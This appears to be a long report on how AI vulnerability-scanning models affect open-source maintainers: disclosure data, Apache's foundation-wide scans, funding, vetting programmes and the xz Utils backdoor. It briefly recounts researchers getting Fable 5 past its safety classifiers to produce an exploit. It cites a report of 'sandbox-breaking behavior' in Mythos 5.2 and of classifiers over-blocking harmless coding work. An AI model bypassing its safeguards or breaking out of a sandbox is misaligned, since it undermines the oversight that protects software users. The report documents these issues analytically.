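By this measure, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or about 36 more vulnerabilities per member per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Flaws that require understanding what the software is meant to do rose about as much as simpler ones that an automatic test can confirm. The members' own teams found about 4 of the published flaws per firm per month before the launch and 32 afterwards. Separately, Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement.

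Compared instead with 26 large firms outside China, the members' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the result is statistically weaker. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing after that, so it misses the months with the largest increase. The lower estimate is still a reason not to treat 120% as a precise figure. Another is that Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules and are mostly much smaller.

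Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repairs. He looked at flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, had reported to vendors. Members fixed these about as fast as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also shipped fixes for the members' flaws as quickly as before, a median of one day after publication.

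These measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed and published yet, so they would miss a backlog. The members reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, but Mosk's estimate implies roughly 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 organisations. He acknowledges that a shortage of people to write repairs may be delaying the rest.

The extra disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the members' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, because the members published many more flaws that attackers were not using. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change noticeably, so Mosk does not claim that Glasswing prevented attacks. Exploitation is so rare that his data could rule out a doubling of that number but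 not a moderate rise or fall, and any benefit might take longer than six months to show.

He also followed 7,237 outside researchers, many of whom earn bounties by finding flaws in other companies' software. They had no access to the model and now had to compete with security teams that did. Researchers who had worked only on the members' code kept working after the launch, but they reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch, and the numbers per person are small. Researchers who had done most of their work on members' code reported about one fewer flaw there every two years.

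Mosk thinks this shift also benefits those outside the firms with access, because more researchers now search code that the model has not reached. It probably does benefit companies with a security team. But if some of those researchers turn to volunteer projects, the maintainers will receive more reports without any more help to deal with them.

### Large firms and volunteers

Most members in Mosk's study employ security teams, own the code they scan and decide when to ship an update. They also chose to take part. A volunteer who receives Anthropic's reports may have none of these advantages, so a doubling of disclosures at Microsoft or Cisco is weak evidence of what the same model would do for a small library.

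The Linux Foundation is the only open-source organisation in the study. When Mosk left out the members one at a time, the estimated effect rose most without the Foundation, to about 140%. His estimate is close to a simple average of the 13 organisations, so this implies that the Foundation's disclosures did not rise at all relative to those of the Chinese firms. One organisation's monthly counts are too noisy to prove much, and disclosures are a poor measure of what the Foundation does for the many projects it supports. But the study offers no evidence that access helped open-source projects as much as it helped companies.

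His results on repair times cover vendors fixing their own products and distributions packaging repairs that somebody else has written. They don't fill this gap, because neither group is in the position of an unpaid maintainer who has to write the repair after work.

Anthropic says customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after it released Claude Security, its scanning product for businesses. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was publicly available. Anthropic also says that, by about the same date, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws it had reported to open-source projects. The flaws may have differed in severity and difficulty, but Anthropic attributes much of the gap in patching to businesses repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and have to go through coordinated disclosure.

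Firefox is open source, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws for a single release while testing Mythos Preview, so an open-source licence does not prevent such repairs. But Mozilla pays its developers and could use the model directly.

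## The Apache Software Foundation: access through a foundation

Most open-source projects don't have paid developers or direct access to Mythos, as Mozilla does. A foundation can obtain access once and use it for many projects. Over three days in August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation scanned 230 repositories (stores of source code) with Claude Mythos 5, then began sending the results to the committees that own the code. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) explains how its Security and Tooling teams did this as participants in Project Glasswing.

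### Scanning 230 repositories in three days

The idea came from Alpha-Omega, whose people had run Mythos on two Apache projects and sent the security team reports detailed enough to be useful. Outsiders were also sending Apache more reports. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Security Team* (2026), Apache received 160 in January and 739 in May. By 1 June it had 1,139 open issues across 149 projects, almost four times as many as on 1 January. The median age of an open issue fell from 105 to 51 days over those months, but a large number of new reports lowers the median even if nobody resolves issues faster. Apache expected people to scan its code with AI models whatever it did, so it preferred to run the scans itself, on terms the projects had set.

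Those terms took the form of threat models. Seventy-five project committees signed up, with more than 180 repositories between them. Each committee wrote down which components matter most, what the software trusts by design, what its operators are responsible for, and what is out of scope. For example, a database project might state that an administrator may run any command, so that a scanner given the threat model won't report this as a flaw. Alpha-Omega supplied instructions that helped an AI model draft these documents from a template, and Apache's security team checked each one against the code.

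The teams then ran Glasswing's scanning software, unmodified, in many parallel sessions, and had all their results after two batches. Each finding came with a draft patch that had passed a separate review, though the Apache Software Foundation does not specify whether a person or a model reviewed the patches. Sensitive findings went to the affected project's private mailing list. The volunteers there decide whether a finding matters and fix the flaw on their own timetable. Since Apache itself found the flaws, no outside reporter was waiting to publish them after 30 or 90 days.

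Apache ordered the reports by how urgent each flaw is given how people actually run the software. It wrote that a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches should not be the first thing a volunteer spends a Saturday on. This ordering addresses the inflated severity ratings that curl's maintainers and Garrity had found in Claude's reports.

### What Apache found, fixed and spent

When Apache described the scans on 3 September, the projects were still working on repairs. Apache reported critical vulnerabilities and few false positives, but it did not publish how many findings there were, how many the committees had rejected or how many fixes they had released. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate accepted fixes per maintainer-hour or compare the scans with Anthropic's 629 patches from 5,087 reports. Apache had also recently accepted a large donation from the developer of the model it assessed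 favourably.

A serious flaw in Apache's web server became public that autumn. Kovacs (2026), in *Apache Patches Critical HTTP Server RCE Found by Anthropic, Google*, reported that it could let an attacker run code on machines that use the HTTP/2 protocol. He credits Anthropic and Google with the discovery, so it is not evidence of what Apache's own scans achieved.

Anthropic donated the use of the model, and Apache has not reported the value of that donation or the hours its staff spent. It did report that a scan with a reviewed threat model cost about one-fifth less than a scan without one. At that rate, the same budget would cover about 25% more code with threat models.

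The committees had to spend their own time to achieve that saving. Suppose a threat model takes six hours to write and agree on. At three hours of triage per report, the volunteers recover that time once the model has spared them two false reports. That seems likely for a busy project, especially as the document also helps with reports from outsiders. Apache plans to make later scans even cheaper by examining only what has changed. Eventually, it plans to let each project start its own scans within a token budget that the foundation manages.

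### What a foundation can do for its projects

Apache could join Glasswing because it is a legal entity that can sign an agreement and answer for a breach of it. It also knows a good deal about its contributors. Project committees elect committers after seeing their work, and contributors file licence agreements with the foundation. It received 47 of these from individuals in May, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes June 17, 2026* (2026). A signature does not prove identity, and someone as patient as Jia Tan could probably have been elected a committer and filed an agreement. But a small central group ran the scans, so Anthropic did not have to vet hundreds of volunteers.

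Apache also had private channels ready. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Security Team* describes the private mailing lists for reports and explains that only the security team assigns CVEs to flaws in Apache software. Apache maintainers therefore don't have to work out who can issue a CVE, whereas the researcher who wrote to Wellnhofer did.

One employee can serve many projects this way. In 2023 Apache had one paid person helping to handle reports for more than 320 projects, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Security Report*. In 2026 it added part-time contractors, including Karwasz, who had led the Log4j project. But at three hours each, the 739 reports from May would still take about 2,200 hours to triage, which is a month of full-time work for 14 people. So the team also has to reduce the work. When a newcomer sends a large batch of reports that look mostly invalid,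 the foundation asks for a few of the most convincing ones and uses those to decide what to do with the rest.

The foundation can't make volunteers repair anything. In November 2025 its security team noted that the committee for Thrift, a tool that lets programs in different languages exchange data, seemed to lack the time to triage reports or even to accept help with them. The office suite OpenOffice had several flaws that were more than a year old. Apache considered stopping its distribution but decided that the flaws were not severe enough. The scans probably missed projects like these, since a committee had to find time for a threat model before it could take part. The 75 that took part represent less than a quarter of Apache's projects.

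Apache also can't easily pay the people who write the repairs, because it has long avoided anything that looks like paying for development. In spring 2026 the committee responsible for Log4j asked to use sponsors' money to pay its members for security triage, release management and documentation. The Apache Software Foundation (2026) recorded in its May minutes that the fundraising office passed the request to the board and asked how to keep such payments from counting as improper private benefit under the rules for charities. Donations can therefore pay for a shared scanning service more easily than for a volunteer's time reviewing patches. In June the board created a project called Magpie, which builds AI agents to triage reports and draft fixes.

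### Resident engineers

Alpha-Omega pays for security engineers in residence as well as scans. These engineers work within a foundation or a large project and help its maintainers with vulnerability reports. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, announced a full-time post of this kind in *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem*. Several large Rust projects had already received reports of real flaws found with AI and fixed them, but maintainers across the ecosystem were also losing hours to plausible but worthless reports. The Eclipse Foundation used a similar grant to add an engineer to its central security team.

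A resident can do things that a scan can't, such as teaching maintainers how to get fewer bad reports. In October, Alpha-Omega drew on its work with Rust to publish advice on documenting what a library is for, so that models don't report flaws in uses it was never meant for. This applies the principle behind Apache's threat models to projects that may never get a scan. Alpha-Omega also supports the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation in handling CVEs for many projects at once.

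The clearest figure for output comes from Drupal, a system for building websites. Alpha-Omega reports that a team there under a resident-engineer grant managed 256 AI-assisted security advisories in five months, or about 51 a month. An advisory normally accompanies a repair, so this figure is better evidence of repairs than a count of findings. It doesn't show how serious the flaws were, how many hours the volunteers spent or how many advisories Drupal would have published without the grant.

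These posts depend on grants, which have been unreliable. Helen Woeste works at OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security audits and runs part of the residency programme with Alpha-Omega. Woeste recalls in *Security Engineer in Residence (SEiR)* that security funding used to rise after each devastating hack and fade as soon as the industry moved on. If funding fades again, a project will have more known flaws than before and nobody to help repair them.

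### Cash and model credits

Announcements of support for open source often list cash together with credits, which the recipient can use only for a company's models. The table lists the two separately.

| Support | Amount | Form | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants from seven technology companies, March 2026 | $12.5 million | Cash | Projects and foundations, through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF |
| Anthropic's donation at Glasswing's launch | $2.5 million | Cash | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF |
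| Anthropic's donation at Glasswing's launch | $1.5 million | Cash | Apache |
| Alpha-Omega's grant for Apache's AI work | $250,000 | Cash | Apache |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, August 2026 | $35 million | Credits | Organisations that help maintainers |

Adding up the cash would probably count some money twice, because Alpha-Omega passes on what its donors give it. Anthropic is one of the seven companies behind the $12.5 million, so Anthropic's $2.5 million may be part of that sum. The Linux Foundation announced the $12.5 million, and Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* confirms that Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage it. Part of the $12.5 million pays for the Rust engineer.

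Apache used $1.5 million from Anthropic to start a Responsible AI Initiative, which aims to raise $10 million and run for at least three years, according to daily.dev. The Defender Advantage Fund is nominally much larger and provides credits. Anthropic wants these credits to be used to patch live flaws in widely used projects, automate scans and repairs in ways that others can copy, and make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. The fund is starting with a few large pilot grants.

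Credits are most useful to a foundation that already has cash for staff. At a hypothetical $200,000 per engineer per year, $12.5 million would pay for about 62 years of skilled work. The $35 million in credits could make those engineers faster but would not pay their salaries. An organisation that receives only credits can produce findings and draft patches at very little cost, but then has to find volunteers to review them.

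GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, launched in November 2024 with $1.25 million for 125 projects, pays each project $10,000 directly and gives its maintainers a three-week security course. Maintainers can apply without a foundation, and no intermediary decides how to use the money. For the engineer in Depierre's example, who needs $5,000 a month after tax, $10,000 would replace at most two months' income. But the fund may suit a hobbyist better than a six-month grant, because a hobbyist wouldn't have to quit a job to take the $10,000. The fund does not provide a colleague to triage future reports or a private channel for receiving them.

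### Projects without a foundation

Apache's 320 or so projects are a tiny part of open source, and most packages have a single maintainer. A lone maintainer can't simply join Apache, because at least three committee members have to approve each release. Alpha-Omega's mission does include small components maintained by individuals. Its co-founder Michael Winser said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that he wanted to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands of projects". Alpha-Omega's annual budget is a little over $7 million, or about $70 per project if divided among only 100,000 projects, so it can reach that many only through shared tools, package registries and written advice.

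Most organizations that distribute scarce help give it to "critical" projects. *OSS Scanner* describes how Anthropic chooses projects for its free scanning service, which doesn't require them to belong to a foundation. Anthropic considers how many people and projects depend on the software, whether it handles data from strangers, how old it is, how often its maintainers update it, and its OpenSSF criticality score. New projects and copies of existing ones don't usually qualify.

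Measures like these can miss a neglected but widely used library. The original version of OpenSSF's score gave the number of contributors as much weight as the number of dependent projects. If two libraries had the same number of dependents, the one with a single maintainer scored lower, although it probably needed more help. Counting update frequency can also lower a neglected library's score. Anthropic partly compensates by judging each application as a whole and inviting maintainers to explain why their project matters, but a maintainer with no spare time may never apply.

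Anthropic also says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, but it means the main alternative for projects without a foundation excludes many of the projects that would benefit most from a resident engineer.

### Funding from the companies that sell the models

Alpha-Omega's eight backers are the bank Citi and seven companies that sell AI models or products built on them: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's $1.5 million was the largest single cash contribution Apache had ever received, and it equals more than 60% of the foundation's 2024 income. These companies' models help produce the reports that overwhelm maintainers, and the companies also fund the bodies that speak for maintainers. A foundation funded this way may hesitate to publish disappointing results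 or to demand fewer reports, and it would lose a great deal of money if a donor changed its priorities.

The foundations' main answer is that the reports will come anyway, so refusing the money would leave maintainers with just as many reports and less help. This is a persuasive reason to accept support, but not to rely on so few donors. Evan Rusackas, whom Apache thanked for his part in the threat-modelling work, is more enthusiastic. In *Project Glasswing and the ASF*, he calls the programme open source's chance to win the AI era. The call for money also has support outside the industry. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued for funding open source after the PHP flaw disrupted much of the web in October. Quintin (2026) made that argument to the general public in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*.

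Apache's committees, rather than its donors, decide what counts as a flaw and when to fix it. In July, its board also appointed a vice president to coordinate how the foundation governs and manages AI models, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Establish the Office of Vice President, Responsible AI* (2026).

Apache's Tooling team has also built a separate scanning system that can switch between models. A cheap model filters the code, a mid-tier model lists what the code contains, and the strongest model does the difficult analysis. Apache can run the first two stages on its own machines with open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, but in both configurations it describes, the strongest model is one of Anthropic's. If Anthropic withdrew its donation, Apache would keep the threat models, the private lists and the scanning system, but it would have to pay for the most demanding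 part of each scan or find another model to do it.

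## Maintainers who apply for access themselves

A maintainer whose project has no foundation can apply to the AI companies directly. Anthropic's Claude for Open Source and OpenAI's Codex for Open Source give maintainers free subscriptions. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, relax the models' security restrictions for people who pass identity checks. A free subscription leaves those restrictions in place, so a maintainer who wants both a subscription and relaxed restrictions has to apply twice.

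### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and users have to apply for it.

The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the model from answering. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that the classifiers flagged went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most users have no reason to ask about attacks, so a maintainer working through vulnerability reports would probably see it more often. In Anthropic's tests on offensive hacking tasks, with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched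 off, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress.

Researchers at Amazon soon got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls after 19 days, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Fable came back with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic has since reduced these interruptions, and Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as strong as the previous version's.

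The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists work that maintainers can do without vetting: secure code review, threat modelling, patching known flaws, triaging alerts and finding vulnerabilities in their own source code. It warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or exploit testing. However, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published the same month, describes the safeguards on its public models as blocking "most cyber work". A maintainer should get an answer when asking whether a function handles long inputs safely, but not when asking for a working attack. Requests to reproduce a reported crash fall between these cases, and the classifiers can't easily identify the purpose of such a request.

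### Free subscriptions

Anthropic started Claude for Open Source in February 2026 with so little publicity that many people missed it, according to FOSS Force. Successful applicants got six months of Claude Max 20x, which normally cost $200 a month. Each had to be a main maintainer of a project with at least 5,000 GitHub stars or a million monthly npm downloads, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Eligibility Gates And Program Capacity Controls* (2026).

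A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can add to a project with one click. Programmers mostly star software that they have chosen themselves, and few of them would star a decompression library that reaches them through three other libraries. Anthropic has since dropped stars in favour of measures of use and contribution. Under Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions*, an applicant now has to meet one of these criteria:

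- The applicant's projects together have 500 dependent repositories or 100 dependent packages.
- The applicant's packages together have 200,000 downloads a month across public registries.
- The applicant is a listed committer or maintainer of a recognised foundation or language project.
- Other people's public repositories have merged 100 of the applicant's pull requests in the past year.
- One of the applicant's repositories has merged contributions from 20 outsiders in the past year.
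- One of the applicant's repositories has an OpenSSF criticality score of at least 0.4.

The download threshold is a fifth of the original and now covers registries besides npm. But the criteria still favour software that people install through a registry. If a manufacturer copies a C library's source code into a router, no download counter or dependency graph records it. The maintainer of such a library can instead apply under a discretionary track by explaining in up to 500 words why other software depends on the project.

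All applicants must be adults with a GitHub account at least two years old and some public activity in the past 90 days. They must also live in a country where Anthropic offers Claude.ai and must not be subject to US sanctions or export restrictions. The subscription is now to Claude Ultra and still lasts six months, after which recipients can reapply. Anthropic does not notify people it turns down, and they cannot appeal. It has capped the programme at 10,000 recipients, about 0.5% of the 1.9 million maintainers in the ecosyste.ms index.

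According to OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source*, core maintainers and people who run widely used public projects can apply for six months of ChatGPT Pro, which includes the coding agent Codex. OpenAI publishes no numerical thresholds for eligibility. Others can apply by explaining why their project matters. Some projects also get credits for automating work such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases.

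These subscriptions let maintainers use a model more but do not change what it will help with. A maintainer with a free Claude Ultra subscription can use Fable heavily, but all its safeguards still apply. Keeping usage limits separate from safeguards makes sense because the popularity of a maintainer's code is weak evidence of how the maintainer would use a tool that writes exploits. The free subscription is still a useful first step, since both vetting programmes require a paid plan and Anthropic lists Ultra as eligible.

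### What Codex Security adds

Recipients of Codex for Open Source can also ask for Codex Security, a tool that scans a project for vulnerabilities and drafts repairs. OpenAI reviews each request separately and limits access to core maintainers who have permission to change the project's code (write access). OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) had already described plans for free scans of selected non-commercial projects with an earlier tool, Aardvark.

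Codex Security first works out the project's threat model, or takes one from the maintainer. It then looks for possible vulnerabilities, checks whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, collects evidence, and writes and tests a patch. The maintainer decides which findings to pursue and which changes to accept. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the version that runs inside Codex can also triage existing reports, such as those from a bug bounty. For a project with a backlog like curl's, triage could be more useful than another list of findings.

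By June, Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI's software had classed more than 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI did not say how many of these were in open-source projects or how serious they were. The software's count may also include findings in code that somebody deleted or rewrote for another reason.

Codex Security gives a maintainer a prepared procedure for finding and repairing flaws. OpenAI directs users doing defensive work outside its Codex plugin to Daybreak, where they can apply to have fewer of their requests refused.

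### Vetting for individuals

Since 6 October, the Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2. They need a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, according to the current version of its *Cyber Verification Program*.

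OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red, and OpenAI accepts individual applications only for Blue. Applicants must be adults with an eligible paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves their identity when they sign in. OpenAI also checks a government ID and runs "know your customer" checks like a bank's, as described in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key makes it harder for an attacker who could not pass these checks to take over a vetted account. For the same reason, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in methods for Defense Access from 15 December.

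| | Claude for Open Source | Codex for Open Source | Defense Access (Anthropic) | Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Claude Ultra | ChatGPT Pro with Codex, and credits for some projects | Fewer blocks on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Fewer refusals on some GPT models |
| Eligibility | Adults in supported countries with a widely used project or another qualifying contribution | Core maintainers and people who run widely used projects | People who do security work, including maintainers, on a paid plan | Adults in supported regions on a paid plan |
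| Identity check | GitHub account at least two years old | None listed | Photo ID and possibly a selfie | Government ID and a hardware key |
| Duration | Six months, then reapply | Six months | No fixed end, but Anthropic can withdraw access | As long as the user and account meet OpenAI's conditions |
| Usage limits | Those of Ultra, with a charge for extra use | Those of ChatGPT Pro | On Max and Ultra, Mythos and Fable share up to half the weekly allowance; on Pro, Mythos requires usage credits | Those of the user's plan |
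| Permitted security work | What the standard safeguards allow | What the standard safeguards allow | Triage and validation of vulnerabilities, malware analysis and incident response | Triage, code review, malware analysis and testing of patches |

Anthropic lets individuals use Defense Access on their own code and for independent bug-bounty research, but requires separate approval for client work. OpenAI limits Blue to systems that the user owns, operates or has permission to test. Maintainers who cannot afford Daybreak can ask for subsidised use through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, though OpenAI does not promise to grant it.

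Individual access only partly helps a maintainer who needs an exploit to test a report. Defense Access covers validating a reported vulnerability, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for its Red Team tier, which is open only to organisations. OpenAI likewise reserves proof-of-concept exploits for Daybreak Red.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how many advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login, its models completed at different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model available through Red, completed 95%. One published example is a request for a tool that decrypts a browser's stored cookies, which a maintainer would not need to repair a library. Blue may therefore help with ordinary triage much more than these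 figures suggest, but a maintainer who asks for a complete exploit will probably be refused.

Blue also has no effect on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. An individual who passes Anthropic's checks can use its strongest model for defensive work, while one who passes OpenAI's has to use an older model to get fewer refusals.

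### A pseudonymous maintainer in an unsupported country

Suppose a maintainer known online only as Wren looks after a small C library that reads an image format. Manufacturers have copied it into millions of cameras and printers. She does not want to reveal her legal name, and she lives in a country where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its products. The table compares her case with each programme's rules, using invented figures.

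| Programme and rule | Wren's situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Open Source: 500 dependent repositories or 100 packages | 60 repositories and 12 packages | Fails |
| 200,000 downloads a month | 3,000 | Fails |
| Role in a recognised foundation or language project | None | Fails |
| 100 pull requests merged elsewhere | 5 | Fails |
| 20 outside contributors | 4 | Fails |
| Criticality score of 0.4 | 0.3 | Fails |
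| Discretionary track | Code in millions of devices | May pass |
| GitHub account and recent activity | Nine years old, with a release last month | Passes |
| Adult living in a supported country | Adult in an unsupported country | Fails |
| Codex for Open Source: core maintainer | Only maintainer | Passes, but cannot get ChatGPT |
| Codex Security: write access | Has it | Passes, but cannot get Codex |
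| Defense Access: paid plan | Cannot buy one | Fails |
| Defense Access: photo ID | Unwilling to show it | Fails |
| Daybreak Blue: region, paid plan and hardware key | Has a key, but lives in the wrong region | Fails |
| Daybreak Blue: government ID | Unwilling to show it | Fails |

Wren would still get nothing if she agreed to show her passport but stayed where she is. If she moved to a supported country, she could apply for both free subscriptions without showing it, although Anthropic can ask approved applicants for further proof of eligibility. Accepting Claude Ultra would also allow Anthropic to publish her name, GitHub username and project.

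If she moved and showed her passport, she could apply for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue. Neither requires a minimum number of downloads or dependents, so her library's apparent unimportance would affect only whether she had to pay for the plan herself.

The companies have some reason to care where Wren lives. Anthropic says it may exclude an organisation from its vetting programme because of the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to share its access. A government could compel a single maintainer too, perhaps more easily. But the country rule also denies Wren the advantage over attackers that vetted access is supposed to provide. Attackers in her country can download GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that built Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, and Wren can use the same model if she can pay for the computing.

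Maintainers in supported countries can also lose access. June's export controls cut off all users, including those in the United States. When the government began to relax the controls, it first approved Mythos 5 for US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

Applicants who are willing to show a passport may still fail verification. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described getting into Anthropic's programme instantly but repeatedly failing OpenAI's check, even though Persona, the company that examined the ID, had accepted it. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. It has also admitted that it removed access from some individual Blue users because of a technical error in its process. Those users had to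 apply again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

### xz Utils: a trusted maintainer with a false name

The case for identity checks rests partly on what happened to xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in nearly every Linux distribution. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to Lasse Collin, its author and maintainer. The next year several other accounts, probably also false, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

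In February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 of xz with a hidden backdoor. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test files. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look. On affected systems, anyone holding a particular secret key could run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached most distributions' stable releases.

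By then Jia Tan would have looked like a strong candidate for today's free subscriptions. The GitHub account was three years old and active, and the project was important enough for Anthropic's discretionary track. Jia Tan also had the write access that OpenAI requires for Codex Security. Apart from the country rules, the only serious obstacle would have been the identity check for Defense Access or Daybreak.

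That check might have deterred an ordinary criminal, or at least left investigators with a name and a photograph. But nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and many security researchers suspect a government. An intelligence service could obtain a genuine passport in a false name, or have an employee with a clean record apply. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that asking for identification and professional details will not prevent all misuse.

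A stronger model might not have made Jia Tan more dangerous to xz's users, because someone who can add a backdoor to the next release does not need help finding existing flaws. Collin might have gained more from a model, for instance by using it to review Jia Tan's changes and compare each release package with the repository.

### Access to one's own code

An AI company could let maintainers use a less restricted model only on the projects they maintain. At present, users promise to respect such limits. The company could enforce them by having the maintainer sign in through GitHub, checking that she has write access to the project, and running the model in a closed environment that contains only that project.

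The best argument for this arrangement is that maintainers already have more power over their users than the model would add. Wren could harm the owners of those cameras by publishing a malicious version, and the manufacturers already accept that risk. But a malicious release leaves evidence, as Jia Tan's did, and it affects only people who install it. If Wren used the model to find an old flaw and sold it, there would be no suspicious change to trace, and the flaw would already be in every copy. The limit would at least stop a dishonest maintainer from using the model on thousands of other projects.

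Ownership is also harder to check for open-source software than for a company's private code. OpenSSL's licence, for example, lets anyone copy the code into a new repository and control the copy. The AI company would therefore have to confirm that the applicant controls the upstream project, perhaps from its release history and the software that depends on it. It would also have to decide whether access covers the project's dependencies. A maintainer investigating a crash may find that the fault is in a library somebody else maintains, and if her access were strictly limited to her own project, she couldn't use it to investigate further.

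### Scan-only tools

Scan-only tools such as Claude Security restrict users further, since they cannot direct the model. Anthropic offers Claude Security only to Enterprise customers, so an individual maintainer would have to apply for the free OSS Scanner service or wait for another organisation to build a suitable tool. Since the autumn, Anthropic has accepted applications from organisations that want to put its models into defensive products whose users cannot prompt the model or see its raw output. A code-hosting company could offer maintainers a scanner on these terms.

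This would suit Wren's wish for privacy, because the host could check her control of the project without knowing her legal name. The host would still need to make that check for the upstream project. A scan-only tool won't write an exploit on request, but its findings show the user where the flaws are, and an attacker can use a patch to work out an exploit. Wren would lose the chance to ask follow-up questions or have the model try a different repair.

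### Logging and sponsorship

Both companies monitor vetted users. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme, except some organisations, to let it keep their data. When it launched Mythos 5, it set the retention period at 30 days in almost all cases. It also promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train new models on it. Records of users' requests can expose someone who claims to be repairing a library and then asks for help breaking into a company's server, but they are less useful when an honest maintainer and a dishonest one make the same request.

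A company could also check whether the flaws a maintainer finds with the model ever get fixed. A maintainer who keeps finding serious flaws and never repairs them might be selling them. But she might be overloaded, like many of the maintainers who received Anthropic's reports, so unrepaired flaws could justify asking her about them but not withdrawing her access. This check would require the company to keep records for longer than 30 days.

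Applicants could provide sponsors who know their work instead of a passport, as on Openwall's private mailing lists. An AI company could ask for two sponsors from different projects and suspend the sponsors' access if they vouched carelessly. Jia Tan might have passed this test too, because Collin trusted him and he had corresponded with distribution developers while pressing them to adopt the new version. The risk of losing access would also make sponsors less willing to vouch for strangers, so a maintainer who works alone and knows few people might not find a sponsor.

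Anthropic's rules for organisations allow something close to sponsorship. An organisation approved for Defense Access can add users with no new application and no fixed limit, as long as those users meet the security requirements and work on the organisation's own code. Anthropic asks for verification details about the organisation and the applicant, but lists no passport check for users added later. A foundation could therefore add a pseudonymous maintainer of one of its projects if it was willing to take responsibility for her.

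No single check would have stopped Jia Tan, but a dishonest maintainer would gain fairly little from a scan-only tool limited to projects they had maintained for years. The companies could reasonably offer such a tool without asking for a passport, and require identity checks only for people who want to direct the model themselves. This would help Wren only if the companies were also willing and legally able to serve her country. Otherwise she would depend on others to send her findings or patches, which she can receive without an account.

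### Maintainers who decline

Some maintainers would refuse access even if they qualified. In April 2024 the council of the Linux distribution Gentoo banned contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. The following month the NetBSD operating system project adopted a rule that AI-generated code is presumed to be legally tainted and needs the core developers' written approval before anyone adds it. A free subscription would be of limited use to a project with such a policy, though its maintainers might still use a model to check a report without accepting any of the model's code.

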